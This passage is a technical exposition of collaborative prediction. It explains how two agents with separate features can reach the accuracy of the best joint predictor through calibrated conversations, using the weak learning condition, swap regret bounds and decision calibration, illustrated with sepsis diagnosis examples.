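Suppose Alice's predictors have the form f_A + b_A, where b_A is any constant and f_A, the part that depends on her features, always lies between −C and C. Suppose also that if f_A is allowed, so is any scaled-down version, such as f_A/2. Bob's predictors have the same form, and each joint predictor is the sum of one of Alice's and one of Bob's. Collina and colleagues prove that, for C of at least 1/2, such classes satisfy the weak learning condition with

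w(γ) = γ²/(16C²).

Linear predictors fit this description if their features and coefficients are bounded. So do many nonlinear functions of Alice's features or of Bob's, as long as the joint predictor only adds the two contributions.

The proof looks for a correlation. Let μ be the average outcome, which is the best constant, and let e = y − μ be the part of the outcome that the constant misses. Let g be the amount by which the joint predictor differs from μ. Write E for the average over the distribution. The joint predictor's gain is

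E[e²] − E[(g − e)²] = 2E[ge] − E[g²].

If this is at least γ, then E[ge] is at least γ/2, because E[g²] cannot be negative. Since g equals f_A + f_B plus a constant, and the constant adds nothing to E[ge] because e averages to zero, E[f_A e] + E[f_B e] ≥ γ/2. At least one of these two terms is therefore at least γ/4, and we assume it is Alice's, E[f_A e].

Her feature is then correlated with what the constant misses, but f_A itself may be a bad adjustment because it can be far too large. She therefore predicts μ + a·f_A for a small a between 0 and 1. Her gain is

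2a E[f_A e] − a² E[f_A²] ≥ aγ/2 − a²C²,

and a = γ/(4C²) makes the right side as large as possible, namely γ²/(16C²).

With C = 1 and a joint gain of 0.1, one of the agents has a correlation term of at least 0.025. Scaling f_A by a = 0.025 guarantees a gain of 0.00125 − 0.000625 = 0.000625, or 1/160 of the joint gain. Even a joint gain of 0.25, the largest possible for outcomes between 0 and 1, guarantees only about 0.004.

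Because this margin is so small, the boosting theorem gives a useful bound only when swap regret is very low. For these classes 2w⁻¹(r) is 8C√r, so with C = 1, getting within 0.1 of the best joint predictor's average error requires an average swap regret of at most about 0.00016. For the same average joint gain, the guarantee is weakest when the gain is spread evenly over all groups. A joint gain of 0.2 on half of the days guarantees an average own-class gain of 0.00125, twice as much as a joint gain of 0.1 every day.

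Actual gains can be far larger than the guarantee. In the earlier protein example, where Alice knows the normal level and Bob knows the current one, the joint gain is 0.25, and Bob's best linear predictor gains 0.125 by itself. The current level can be as high as 2, so C is 2 and the guaranteed gain is only about 0.001.

That example also shows why an agent's predictions should be tested for swap regret against the partner's class. Bob's predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 are more accurate overall than Alice's best predictor, the constant 0.5, so his external regret to her class is negative. But for the patients for whom he predicts 0.5, one minus the normal level is exactly right, so his swap regret to her class is 0.125 per day. His predictions fail the test until someone uses her information for those patients.

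The boosting theorem guarantees only a minimum level of accuracy, and predictions that satisfy its conditions can beat the joint class. In the example where sepsis requires both signs, the best joint linear predictor has an average error of 1/16, but any sequence of predictions with no swap regret to either agent's linear class must be perfect. If a group mixed patients who develop sepsis with patients who don't, some of the healthy patients would lack one of the signs, and the agent who sees that sign could improve the group's predictions.

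### Features that cancel each other's noise

The square in the margin function reflects a real difficulty, not just a crude proof. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which two features are almost useless separately but predict very accurately together, because one cancels the noise in the other.

We can adapt it to the protein example by letting sepsis raise the current level by s instead of 1. When s is small, most of the variation in Bob's measurement comes from differences in normal levels, which are unrelated to sepsis. Alice sees the normal level, so she knows the noise in Bob's measurement exactly but nothing about the outcome. Subtracting her number from Bob's leaves s for patients who develop sepsis and 0 for the others. Dividing by s then gives the outcome, so the combination of their numbers that predicts it has coefficients of size 1/s.

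| Rise caused by sepsis (s) | Joint gain, any coefficients | Joint gain, coefficients between −1 and 1 | Bob's gain alone | Alice's gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.000025 | 0 |

If coefficients are unlimited, the joint gain stays at 0.25 while Bob's gain shrinks towards zero. Then w(0.25) would have to be positive yet smaller than every entry in Bob's column, so no margin function works unless the predictors are bounded.

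With coefficients between −1 and 1, the joint predictor can still cancel the noise, but it cannot fully scale up the small signal that remains. Between the last two rows, the joint gain falls by a factor of about ten and Bob's gain by a factor of about a hundred. His gain shrinks like the square of the joint gain, so no margin function that shrinks more slowly than γ² can hold for all bounded linear predictors.

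Choosing a larger C allows joint predictors that cancel more noise, but the bound on excess error, 8C√r, grows in proportion to C. When s = 0.01, the perfect joint predictor needs coefficients of 100. Guaranteeing an error within 0.1 of that predictor's would require an average swap regret about 10,000 times smaller than the same guarantee would at C = 1.

These small gains come partly from the restriction to linear predictors. When s is 0.1, the current level can only be 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, and each value determines the outcome. Bob could therefore predict the outcome exactly in this example if his own class included a suitable nonlinear rule.

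### When the condition fails

A richer own class does not help in the earlier example of false consensus, where patients with exactly one of two signs develop sepsis. No function of one agent's sign predicts better than the constant 0.5, so the own-class gain is 0. If the joint class includes the correct rule, its gain is 0.25, and the weak learning condition fails for every margin function.

If the joint class contains only linear predictors, the condition holds, but the joint gain for these patients is zero. The boosting theorem is still correct but isn't useful, because the benchmark is no better than a coin toss.

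Collina and colleagues use this example to show that the condition fails if joint predictors may multiply Alice's and Bob's contributions instead of adding them. By the same argument, it fails for any joint class that can express "exactly one of the two signs", including decision trees that can split on both signs and all but the simplest neural networks. So the theorem can't guarantee, for every possible population, that Alice and Bob will match the best neural network trained on all their features. The proof applies the condition only to the groups of days that occur, so the conclusion may still hold for real patients, but nobody can guarantee that in advance from the classes alone.

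Collina and colleagues show that no proof can do without the weak learning condition if it uses only the predictions' swap regret to each agent's own class. If the joint class beats the best constant on some distribution but neither own class does, the agents can predict that constant every day. All days then form a single group, so the swap regret to both own classes tends to zero as the number of days grows, while the external regret to the joint class stays positive. Globus-Harris and colleagues had already proved the same kind of result for one agent.

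(The printed proof for two agents assumes that such a distribution exists whenever the condition fails for every margin function. For linear predictors with unlimited coefficients it does not, because the correlation argument always gives one agent some gain. But the noise-cancelling example leads to nearly the same conclusion. If Alice and Bob always predict 0.5, a small enough s makes their average swap regret as small as we like, while their average external regret stays at 0.25.)

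Agents can communicate well even when the weak learning condition fails. In the two-sign example, Alice and Bob could each send one bit indicating whether their sign is present, and anyone who heard both bits would know the outcome. For agents who share a payoff and know the joint distribution of their observations, Bedaywi and colleagues prove that a version of the condition implies that a short, useful exchange exists, whose length does not depend on how many different observations each agent might make. The two-sign example shows that the reverse is false. Bedaywi and colleagues regard weak learning as the least restrictive of the assumptions behind earlier results on agreement. Their own method assumes only that some short exchange works, but it also requires a known distribution, and its running time grows with the number of possible observations.

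### Comparison with information substitutes

Frongillo and colleagues require one agent's information to be worth no more to someone who already has the other's. To compare this with weak learning, Collina and colleagues restate it for classes of predictors. For every distribution, adding Bob's features to Alice's must lower the error by no more than Bob's features would lower it alone. In terms of gains over the best constant, this means

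joint gain ≤ Alice's gain + Bob's gain.

Under the substitutes condition, if the joint gain is γ, one of the agents must gain at least γ/2. The weak learning condition therefore holds with w(γ) = γ/2.

Weak learning does not imply the substitutes condition. In the noise-cancelling table with s = 0.1 and limited coefficients, the joint gain is 0.0475, while Alice's and Bob's separate gains add up to only 0.0025. Bounded linear predictors therefore violate the substitutes condition, although they satisfy weak learning with the smaller margin γ²/(16C²). The earlier example of two tests for a rare disease also violates the substitutes condition, because their joint gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains, whereas weak learning only requires that a single test be of some use.

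The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. With w(γ) = γ/2, the excess error is at most 4r, compared with 8C√r for linear predictors. When C = 1, an average swap regret r of up to 0.025 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1, and this is 160 times the regret that the bound for linear predictors allows.

The original theorem of Frongillo and colleagues is not a special case of the boosting theorem. Its condition concerns one prior, and its benchmark is the pooled posterior. The boosting theorem could match that benchmark only if the joint class contained every function of both agents' features, and the two-sign population would then violate the weak learning condition.

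## Reaching joint accuracy in the online adversarial setting

The boosting theorem requires a single sequence of predictions with no swap regret to either Alice's class of predictors or Bob's. Neither agent can produce one alone, because Alice sees only the bedside observations and Bob sees only the laboratory data. Collina and colleagues therefore have each agent guarantee no swap regret to their own class. They prove that a long enough conversation contains a round in which both guarantees nearly hold.

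### Conversation swap regret

Bob has no conversation swap regret if no predictor in H_B has a lower squared error than p on the days when Alice said v in round k − 1 and Bob answered p in round k. This must hold for every even round k and every pair of values v and p. Alice must meet the same condition in the odd rounds, with H_A in place of H_B.

The formal version puts Alice's predictions into buckets, as before, and S(k, i) is again the set of days on which her prediction in round k − 1 falls into bucket i. For every even k and every i, Bob needs

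Σ (p − y)² − Σₚ [ min Σ (h(x) − y)² ] ≤ f(|S(k, i)|).

The first sum runs over the days in S(k, i), the minimum is over the predictors h in H_B, and the innermost sum runs over the days in S(k, i) on which Bob answered p.

If H_B contains the constants, this condition implies conversation calibration, just as having no ordinary swap regret implies ordinary calibration. If the swap regret over n days is f rather than zero, the distance to calibration is only guaranteed to be at most √(nf). For example, if n is 10,000 and f is 100, the swap regret is 0.01 per day, but the distance to calibration may be as large as 0.1 per day.

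An agent who repeats the other's predictions can pass the calibration test, but will fail this one if the agent's own features would improve those predictions. On the earlier 100 patients for whom Alice opens with 0.7, Bob's total squared error is 21 if he echoes her and 15 if he uses his laboratory data. If H_B contains the better predictor, his conversation swap regret is 6. He can still pass by echoing Alice if nothing in H_B does better, which is more likely when H_B is small. For example, if H_B contained only constants, he could keep repeating 0.7 and pass.

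### Why the agents can't stop when they agree

Conversation swap regret implies conversation calibration, so the agreement theorem applies, and most conversations would soon reach ε-agreement. But the predictions they agree on need not satisfy Alice's test and Bob's test together, as the earlier protein example shows. In that example, Alice knows the normal level and Bob knows the current one, both use linear predictors, and the four kinds of patient are equally common.

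| Normal level | Current level | Outcome | Round 1 (Alice) | Round 2 (Bob) | Round 3 (Alice) | Round 4 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | | | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents stop at the first ε-agreement, they settle on 0.5 for the two middle kinds of patient, and the final predictions have an average squared error of 0.125 instead of 0.

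Both agents have passed every test so far, because neither could have predicted better from their own feature when they spoke. But on the days when both said 0.5, Alice's feature predicts the outcome perfectly, and the conversation ends before she can use it. Her guarantee covers all the days on which she said 0.5, while the stopping rule selects only some of those days based on Bob's reply, which she hadn't seen when she spoke.

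The problem recurs in every round. The final prediction comes from round 2 on some days and from round 3 or round 7 on others. The subset of days that end in a given round depends on what the last speaker said, so the other agent's guarantee may fail on that subset.

Collina and colleagues therefore have Alice and Bob talk for exactly K rounds every day, even if they agree earlier, and take the prediction in round K as the day's answer. In the table, when Bob says 0.5, Alice now has to reply in round 3. Her condition applies to exactly those days, so she must use the normal level, and the error falls to zero. The agents can agree in one round and disagree in the next, as they do here for the two middle kinds of patient.

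### A round in which both guarantees hold

The agreement theorem allowed each conversation to reach agreement in its own round. The new proof needs one pair of adjacent rounds in which the agents nearly agree on most days. The argument again uses squared error. Assume for now that both agents meet their conditions exactly. Alice's opening predictions are then calibrated, so their average squared error is at most 0.25. Each later round lowers the total by at least ε² for every day on which the new prediction is ε or more away from the previous one. There are K − 1 such rounds, and the error cannot fall below zero, so in at least one of them the share of days with a change of ε or more is at most

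1/(4(K − 1)ε²).

With K = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, this is 2.5% of days. The published bound is about twice as large and adds a term for imperfect calibration.

Suppose Alice's predictions in round k + 1 are nearly all close to Bob's in round k. Bob's own condition ensures that his predictions in round k have no swap regret to H_B. Alice's condition ensures that, on each group of days when Bob has just made the same prediction p, her replies are at least as accurate as any single predictor in H_A. Since nearly all of those replies are close to p, p itself is nearly as accurate as any predictor in H_A. Bob's predictions therefore also have little swap regret to H_A, even though he knows nothing about Alice's features.

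This step depends on conditioning Alice's regret on Bob's last prediction, which tests her on the same groups of days used to compute his swap regret. Ordinary swap regret would group her days by her own replies, and those groups may not match Bob's even when every reply is within 0.01 of his prediction.

Alice is tested only on buckets of similar predictions, so the proof rounds Bob's predictions to a single value in each bucket. Rounding moves each prediction by at most half a bucket width. The proof shows little swap regret only for the rounded sequence, so the boosting theorem has to allow for a small distance to swap regret.

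The remaining swap regret comes from differences between the two predictions' squared errors. On days of near agreement, the difference is at most proportional to ε, but on other days it may not shrink with ε. A smaller ε reduces the regret from days of near agreement but allows more of the other days. When ε is about K^(−1/3), the two kinds of days contribute the same amount, and the total is at most 8(1/(2K))^(1/3) per day.

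### From that round to the final prediction

If the weak learning condition holds with margin w, the boosting theorem applies at round k, so an average swap regret of r implies an average excess error of at most 2w⁻¹(r), plus a small rounding term.

However, Alice and Bob don't know which round this is. They may not be able to find it from the record of past days, because the proof only shows that it exists for the whole sequence of T days. So the guarantee must also hold at round K.

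Low swap regret in one round doesn't guarantee low swap regret in later rounds. Between rounds 1 and 2 in the table, the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125, but the swap regret to Alice's class rises from 0 to 0.125. External regret, however, measures the total squared error against a fixed benchmark, so it falls whenever the error falls. Calibrated replies never raise the total error, apart from small terms for imperfect calibration, so the external regret to H_J is at most slightly larger in round K than in round k.

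Putting the steps together, Collina and colleagues bound the average excess error of the final predictions over the best joint predictor by

2w⁻¹( 8((β′ + 1/K)/2)^(1/3) + 5.5β ) + 1.5(g_A + g_B) + 3Kβ′.

Here g_A and g_B are the bucket widths. The term β adds the agents' swap regret per day to these widths, and β′ adds their distance to calibration per day instead. All of these shrink as T grows. A longer conversation contains a better round k but also leaves more later rounds in which small errors can accumulate, so the number of rounds K has to grow with T, but slowly.

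### A shorter argument that skips agreement

The cube root comes from measuring how far apart the predictions are and then converting that distance back into squared error. Comparing the squared errors directly avoids the cube root. We again assume that both agents meet their conditions exactly, and let E_k be the average squared error in round k.

1. For each value that Bob announces in round k, Alice's replies in round k + 1 are at least as accurate as the best predictor in H_A on those days.
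2. The swap regret of Bob's predictions to H_A is therefore at most E_k − E_{k+1} per day, the amount by which her replies improve on his predictions.
3. The error starts at 0.25 or less and cannot fall below zero, so one of the K − 1 replies improves it by at most 1/(4(K − 1)).

The prediction before that reply has an average swap regret of at most 1/(4(K − 1)) relative to the two classes together. The rest of the proof stays the same. The agents nearly agree at this point, because a calibrated reply that barely lowers the error can be far from the previous prediction on only a few days, but the proof no longer uses this.

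For bounded linear predictors, 2w⁻¹(r) is 8C√r, where C limits the size of each agent's contribution. The shorter argument then bounds the excess error by 4C/√(K − 1). With C = 1, this guarantees an excess of at most 0.1 after about 1,600 rounds. The published bound guarantees the same only after about 67 trillion rounds, even if we set every term except 1/K to zero.

### Building an agent from ordinary regression

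An engineer can meet the condition in three stages, starting from a method that only has low external regret to the agent's own class.

For linear predictors, Collina and colleagues start from an online regression method that Azoury and Warmuth published in 1999. Each day it fits a linear predictor to all earlier days by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients. It also includes today's features in the fit, with a pretend outcome of 0, which keeps the prediction from becoming extreme when today's patient is unlike any earlier one. If there are d features and their vector has length at most 1, the external regret to a predictor with coefficients θ is at most

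2d ln(T + 1) + ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. With 10 features, 10,000 days and ‖θ‖² = 1, the total is about 185, or less than 0.02 per day, whatever the opponent does.

The second stage turns external regret into swap regret. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gives a reduction that works for any class with a low-regret method, provided an opponent cannot exploit the class's complexity too much. Bounded linear predictors meet this condition. The reduction adapts earlier techniques by Blum and Mansour and by Ito.

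The basic idea is to run one copy of the regression method for each grid value. The copy for 0.4 covers the days when the forecaster says 0.4, so it can learn which predictor would have been best on those days. Each day, every copy takes the features and outputs a value. If the copy for 0.4 outputs 0.4, the forecaster can say 0.4. If instead the copy for 0.4 outputs 0.6 and the copy for 0.6 outputs 0.4, the forecaster says each value with probability 1/2. In general, the forecaster chooses probabilities for the grid values such that drawing a copy with those probabilities and using its output would produce each value with the same probability as before.

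On average, the announced values are then as accurate as the copies' recommendations. Each copy's recommendations are nearly as accurate as the best predictor in the class on the days assigned to that copy, which is what low swap regret requires.

A grid of m values adds a rounding error of order T/m. The random draws add an error of order m√T, because the days each copy actually gets can differ from the expected ones. The two errors have the same order when m = T^(1/4), which gives linear predictors a swap regret of order T^(3/4). The external regret we started with was only logarithmic.

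The third stage adds the conversation as Converse did, with a separate copy for each round and bucket, but each copy is now the whole swap-regret method. Alice uses a single copy in round 1. In each later odd round she uses the copy for Bob's last bucket, and in each even round Bob uses the copy for Alice's last bucket. Unlike in Converse, every copy receives today's features, so Alice can learn that the normal level becomes useful once Bob has said 0.5.

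The computation is modest. With 100 million days, the grid and bucket sizes in the published proof give ten buckets, 100 grid values and seven rounds. Alice needs 31 copies of the swap-regret algorithm, each with 100 regressions, and uses four of them on any one day.

The same argument works for other classes. For a suitable K, the average excess error tends to zero if the agents' classes are not too complex, satisfy the weak learning condition, and each have an online regression method whose regret grows more slowly than T. This guarantee holds for every sequence of patients and outcomes, with high probability over the agents' own random draws.

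### The rate for linear predictors

For linear predictors with bounded coefficients, Collina and colleagues choose K = T^(3/28) and obtain a total regret to the best joint linear predictor of about

T^(55/56),

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on C and the number of features. The average excess is then T^(−1/56), which falls to 0.1 only after 10⁵⁶ days. By then, each conversation lasts a million rounds.

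The constants make this worse. At 10⁵⁶ days with C = 1, the published bound is still at least 2, because the term containing 1/K has a large constant factor. Always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of at most 0.25, so a bound of 2 is uninformative.

(The appendix of the April 2025 version also contains a slip. It derives β′ of order T^(−1/16) but then substitutes T^(−1/8). With the first value, the proof gives only T^(111/112), or 10¹¹² days. The stated rate is still correct, because the shorter argument never converts swap regret into a distance to calibration, and that conversion is the source of the larger term.)

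The shorter argument also allows a better choice of K. If each copy has a swap regret of T^(3/4) and the buckets have width T^(−1/8), each round adds an error of order T^(−1/8). The average excess is then of order 1/√K + K × T^(−1/8), and setting K = T^(1/12) reduces it to order T^(−1/24).

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025) later improved the second stage of the construction in *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction*, reducing the swap regret for linear predictors from T^(3/4) to T^(3/5) when outcomes are 0 or 1. They first measure regret with the forecaster's probabilities instead of the values drawn, which replaces the m√T term with one of order m for the m regression copies. Better rounding reduces the other term from T/m to T/m². Converting the result back into regret for the values drawn loses some of this improvement, leaving a bound of T^(3/5).

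*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) may offer another way to reach joint accuracy. It uses a no-regret algorithm to achieve a swap version of multicalibration, a condition closely related to swap regret.

If we put the T^(3/5) bound of Luo and colleagues into the shorter argument and choose buckets of width T^(−1/5), the total regret is of order T^(14/15):

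| Swap regret of each copy | Proof | Rounds per day | Total regret | Days until T-dependence alone gives an average excess of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | published, through agreement | T^(3/28) | T^(55/56) | 10⁵⁶ |
| T^(3/4) | direct comparison of errors | T^(1/12) | T^(23/24) | 10²⁴ |
| T^(3/5) | direct comparison of errors | T^(2/15) | T^(14/15) | 10¹⁵ |

Even the last figure is far beyond any hospital's records, and it too leaves out the constants. After 10¹⁵ days, K is 100. With C = 1, the term 4C/√(K − 1) alone is then about 0.4, so the bound is still worse than the guarantee from always predicting 0.5.

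The theorem therefore shows that two agents can match the best joint linear predictor in the long run without sharing features or assuming a distribution, but it gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. All the figures in the table are upper bounds for the worst possible sequence of patients. In the protein example, three rounds are enough once both agents have learned their predictors.

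## Agreeing on actions instead of numbers

So far, Alice and Bob have predicted a single number, such as the risk of sepsis. Doctors often have to weigh many possible conditions before choosing a treatment. Alice and Bob can exchange a prediction for every condition, or they can name only the treatment they would choose, which takes fewer rounds.

### Exchanging every prediction

Suppose the outcome has d components, each between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient develops each of d complications. In each round the speaker predicts every component, and the conversation ends once each prediction is within ε of the partner's last prediction for the same component. Collina and colleagues' theorem for this case only requires conversation calibration for each component separately. With perfect calibration, it guarantees that at least a 1 − δ share of conversations end within about d/(ε²δ) rounds.

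Calibrating each component separately is enough because the total squared error is the sum of the errors in the components. A calibrated reply lowers the squared error in each component by the squared difference between the two predictions, and whenever a conversation continues, the predictions differ by at least ε in some component. The total therefore falls by at least ε² that day. If each component is in dispute on only 1/d of the days, the reductions across all d components still add up to the full amount. The factor of d in the bound comes from the starting error, which can now be as large as d per day instead of 1.

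The factor disappears if every patient has exactly one of d diagnoses. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a diagnosis probability p, the average squared error for that diagnosis is p(1 − p), which is at most p. The average forecasts for all the diagnoses add up to 1, so the total error of the opening predictions is at most 1 per day, however large d is. The agents then need no more rounds than for a single number. But Alice still has to state d probabilities every time she speaks, which is hard for a doctor to do.

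### Best responses

In the alternative protocol, each agent names one action from a fixed list. A utility function U(a, y), with values from 0 to 1, gives the value of action a when the outcome is y. Both agents use the same function, so Bob's engineers first have to find out how Alice values each result. Suppose a feverish patient has a virus, a bacterial infection or an abscess, and the utilities are:

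| Action | Virus | Bacterial infection | Abscess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Surgery | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

If Alice gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35, her expected utility is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.68 for antibiotics, 0.61 for surgery and 0.2 for no treatment. She names antibiotics because they are her best response, the action with the highest expected utility under her prediction. The theory requires utility to be linear in the outcome, as it is for anyone who maximizes expected utility over a list of possible diagnoses.

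Alice and Bob ε-agree on actions if each expects, from their own prediction, that the other's action has a payoff within ε of the best. If Bob's probabilities are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, he expects a payoff of 0.67 from surgery and 0.60 from antibiotics. He and Alice name different treatments, but each expects to lose only 0.07 by accepting the other's, so they agree for ε = 0.1.

The agents can also agree on an action while their predictions differ widely. For example, antibiotics are the best response both to probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and to probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.1.

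### Decision calibration

Someone who follows a forecaster's recommendations needs to know whether the recommended action was the best one on average. Decision calibration is enough for this. It requires that, on the days when the forecaster recommends a given action, the average prediction for each component of the outcome equals that component's actual average. The forecaster doesn't also have to be right about each possible list of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and this version comes from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023). The original version required only that the decision maker could correctly estimate the payoff of the recommended actions, whereas this one also gives correct estimates for the alternatives.

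Since utility is linear, the total utility of any action over a group of days depends only on the total outcome. On the days when decision-calibrated predictions recommend antibiotics, the predicted total utility is therefore correct for all three actions. Antibiotics had the highest predicted utility on each of those days, so they also had the highest actual utility over the group. The decision maker therefore has no swap regret, meaning that replacing one action with another on all the days it was chosen would not have increased total utility. Collina and colleagues point out in their tutorial that this guarantee requires only one group of days per action, even if the prediction covers a patient's vital signs and laboratory values for the next 24 hours.

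In a conversation, the predictions must also be unbiased given the partner's last action. Bob is decision-conversation calibrated if, for every even round k, every pair of actions a′ and a, and every component j,

Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ) = 0,

where p is Bob's prediction and the sum runs over the days on which Alice named a′ in round k − 1 and Bob named a in round k. With three actions, he has nine pairs to track in each round. Alice has to meet the same condition in the odd rounds. Bob cannot check this directly, because she never states her predictions. He can only check how well her actions turned out.

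### Why about 1/(εδ) rounds are enough

The proof follows the squared-error argument, but it tracks the utility of the named actions. Take the days on which Alice named a′ and Bob answered a. Because utility is linear and Bob's predictions are unbiased on these days,

Σ [U(a, y) − U(a′, y)] = Σ [U(a, p) − U(a′, p)].

The left side is the actual gain from switching to Bob's action. No term on the right is negative, because a is Bob's best response to p. On days when Alice's action is, by his estimate, more than ε worse than the best action, that day's term is larger than ε.

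Suppose Alice recommends antibiotics for 100 patients, and Bob answers "surgery" for 40 of them.

| Bob's action | Days | Virus | Bacterial infection | Abscess | Utility of antibiotics | Utility of Bob's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 60 | 12 | 42 | 6 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Surgery | 40 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 16.8 | 32.8 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 50 | 34 | 69.6 | 85.6 |

If Bob's probabilities on the 40 surgery days are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, he expects surgery to be better by 0.4 per patient, and the actual gain is 40 × 0.4 = 16. If he had instead predicted 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on half of these days and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 on the other half, his average prediction and the gain would be the same, even if he had assigned the two predictions to the wrong halves.

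Now let a conversation end as soon as the speaker finds the partner's last action within ε of the best. Every conversation that continues past round k then adds more than ε to the total utility in that round, and no group of days ever loses utility. If more than δT conversations are still running after round K, each round from 2 to K has added more than εδT. Total utility cannot exceed T, so

K < 1 + 1/(εδ).

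(The published proof has two slips. It treats every continuing day as one on which the speaker rejects the partner's action, although under the two-sided definition of agreement it may be only the listener who objects. The stopping rule above avoids this problem. The formal theorem also has 2εδ where the argument supports only εδ, because it counts each pair of rounds twice.)

With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a single number and 1,000d for d complications. The dependence on ε improves because utility grows in proportion to the disagreement, so a disagreement of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 in utility but only 0.01 in squared error. The limit doesn't depend on the number of components because utility stays between 0 and 1 regardless.

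The comparison is inexact because ε now measures utility instead of probability. Agreement on numbers within 0.1 doesn't ensure agreement on actions within 0.1. If Alice and Bob differ by nearly 0.1 on each of 20 complications, those differences can add up so that each clearly prefers a different treatment.

As before, long conversations lead to improvement. If at least δT conversations reach round k, the average utility rises by roughly kεδ from the first round.

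### What an action leaves out

An action doesn't reveal how close the decision was. Shi and colleagues construct cases in which this stops the exchange of information almost at once. In a medical version, a patient has three signs, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The risk of sepsis is

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃,

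and the agents have to decide whether to treat, which is right if the patient develops sepsis and wrong otherwise.

If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, Alice opens with 0.7 or 0.3, and Bob infers the first sign, b₁. She infers the second sign from his answer and states the exact risk in round 3. If they exchange actions, Alice recommends treatment when b₁ is +1. Bob can still infer b₁, but his own sign can change the risk by only 0.15, which is too little to reverse the decision, so he repeats her action and she never learns his sign.

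They end up choosing the wrong action for a quarter of patients. These patients have a risk of 0.45 or 0.55, so the two actions are almost equally good. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average loss across all patients is only 0.025.

Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a five-round version of this task. Networks that exchanged probabilities reached the theoretical optimum, while those that exchanged actions stalled as predicted. On the mazes described earlier, agents who exchanged only their preferred move did not steadily improve, unlike those who exchanged probabilities.

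### Enforcing the condition over pairs of actions

Noarov and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps vectors of predictions nearly unbiased on any chosen list of groups of days, against any opponent. It extends the earlier betting argument, in which a simulated critic bets on the forecaster's biases. The critic now has one bet for each combination of component, group and direction of bias. With 20 diagnoses and three actions, there are nine groups, so the critic has 20 × 9 × 2 = 360 bets per round of conversation, compared with the 20 million lists of probabilities in the earlier example of full calibration.

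As before, some random choice of prediction keeps the critic from winning, whatever the outcome. Bob can find it without searching through all possible vectors because, once Alice has named her action, his prediction affects which bets are active only through the action it recommends. Among all predictions that recommend surgery, one is therefore best against the critic's bets for every possible outcome, and Bob can find that prediction by solving a convex optimization problem. He does the same for the other two actions, then draws at random from the three candidates with probabilities that he can compute efficiently.

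Collina and colleagues run a separate copy of this algorithm for each round. The first recommendation comes from Bob's existing model, as in Converse. If |A| is the number of actions, the expected bias in each component over a group of n days is at most of order √(n log(d|A|T)), plus a smaller logarithmic term.

Although the limit on rounds doesn't depend on d, the number of days does. Small biases in d components can add up to a bias in utility d times as large, and Bob needs more data to keep that sum small. Collina and colleagues give a sufficient number of days that grows like

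d³|A|⁵/(ε²δ²).

Part of this comes from generous rounding. Suppose the bias over n days is √n, as in the earlier calculation for a single number, and utilities change no faster than the probabilities. Then 16d²|A|²/(ε²δ²) days are enough for agreement within 1 + 2/(εδ) rounds. For ten diagnoses, three actions and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 144 million days, and the logarithm raises it to a few billion. That is still far too many for one hospital, but far fewer than the 14 trillion needed to agree on a single number. Fewer days are needed because Bob sorts them into nine groups per round instead of thousands of narrow buckets.

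### Matching a policy that sees everything

Agents who agree on an action may still have overlooked a better one. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues compare the agents' choices with those of policies, which are rules that choose an action from a patient's features. As with predictors, there is a class of policies for each agent and a joint class. All three classes include the constant policies, which always choose the same action.

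Decision cross-calibration makes Bob use his laboratory data, which decision calibration alone doesn't do. For every policy c in his class and every pair of actions a and b, it requires his predictions to be unbiased on the days when they recommend a and c recommends b. Suppose c recommends surgery whenever a certain laboratory value is high. On the days when Bob recommends antibiotics and c recommends surgery, his predictions must be right on average, so they give the correct total utility for both treatments. Since he expected more from antibiotics on those days, antibiotics were at least as good as surgery. The same holds for every other policy in his class, so he has no swap regret to the class. Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for this condition in 2025, and the agents run a copy of it for each round and each action that the partner may have just named.

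The weak learning condition carries over with utility in place of squared error. It holds with margin w if, on every group of days and for every γ:

If the best joint policy beats the best constant action by at least γ, then some policy in Alice's or Bob's own class beats that action by at least w(γ).

By the same reasoning as in the boosting theorem, if the actions have an average swap regret of r relative to each agent's own policy class, they fall short of the best joint policy by at most 2w⁻¹(r) per day. The agents again talk for a fixed number of rounds K and act on the last one. If K grows with T, but more slowly than √T, the average shortfall tends to zero for every sequence of patients. The guarantee covers finite policy classes. The bound depends on their size only logarithmically, but the algorithm must track biases separately for each policy, so very large classes are impractical.

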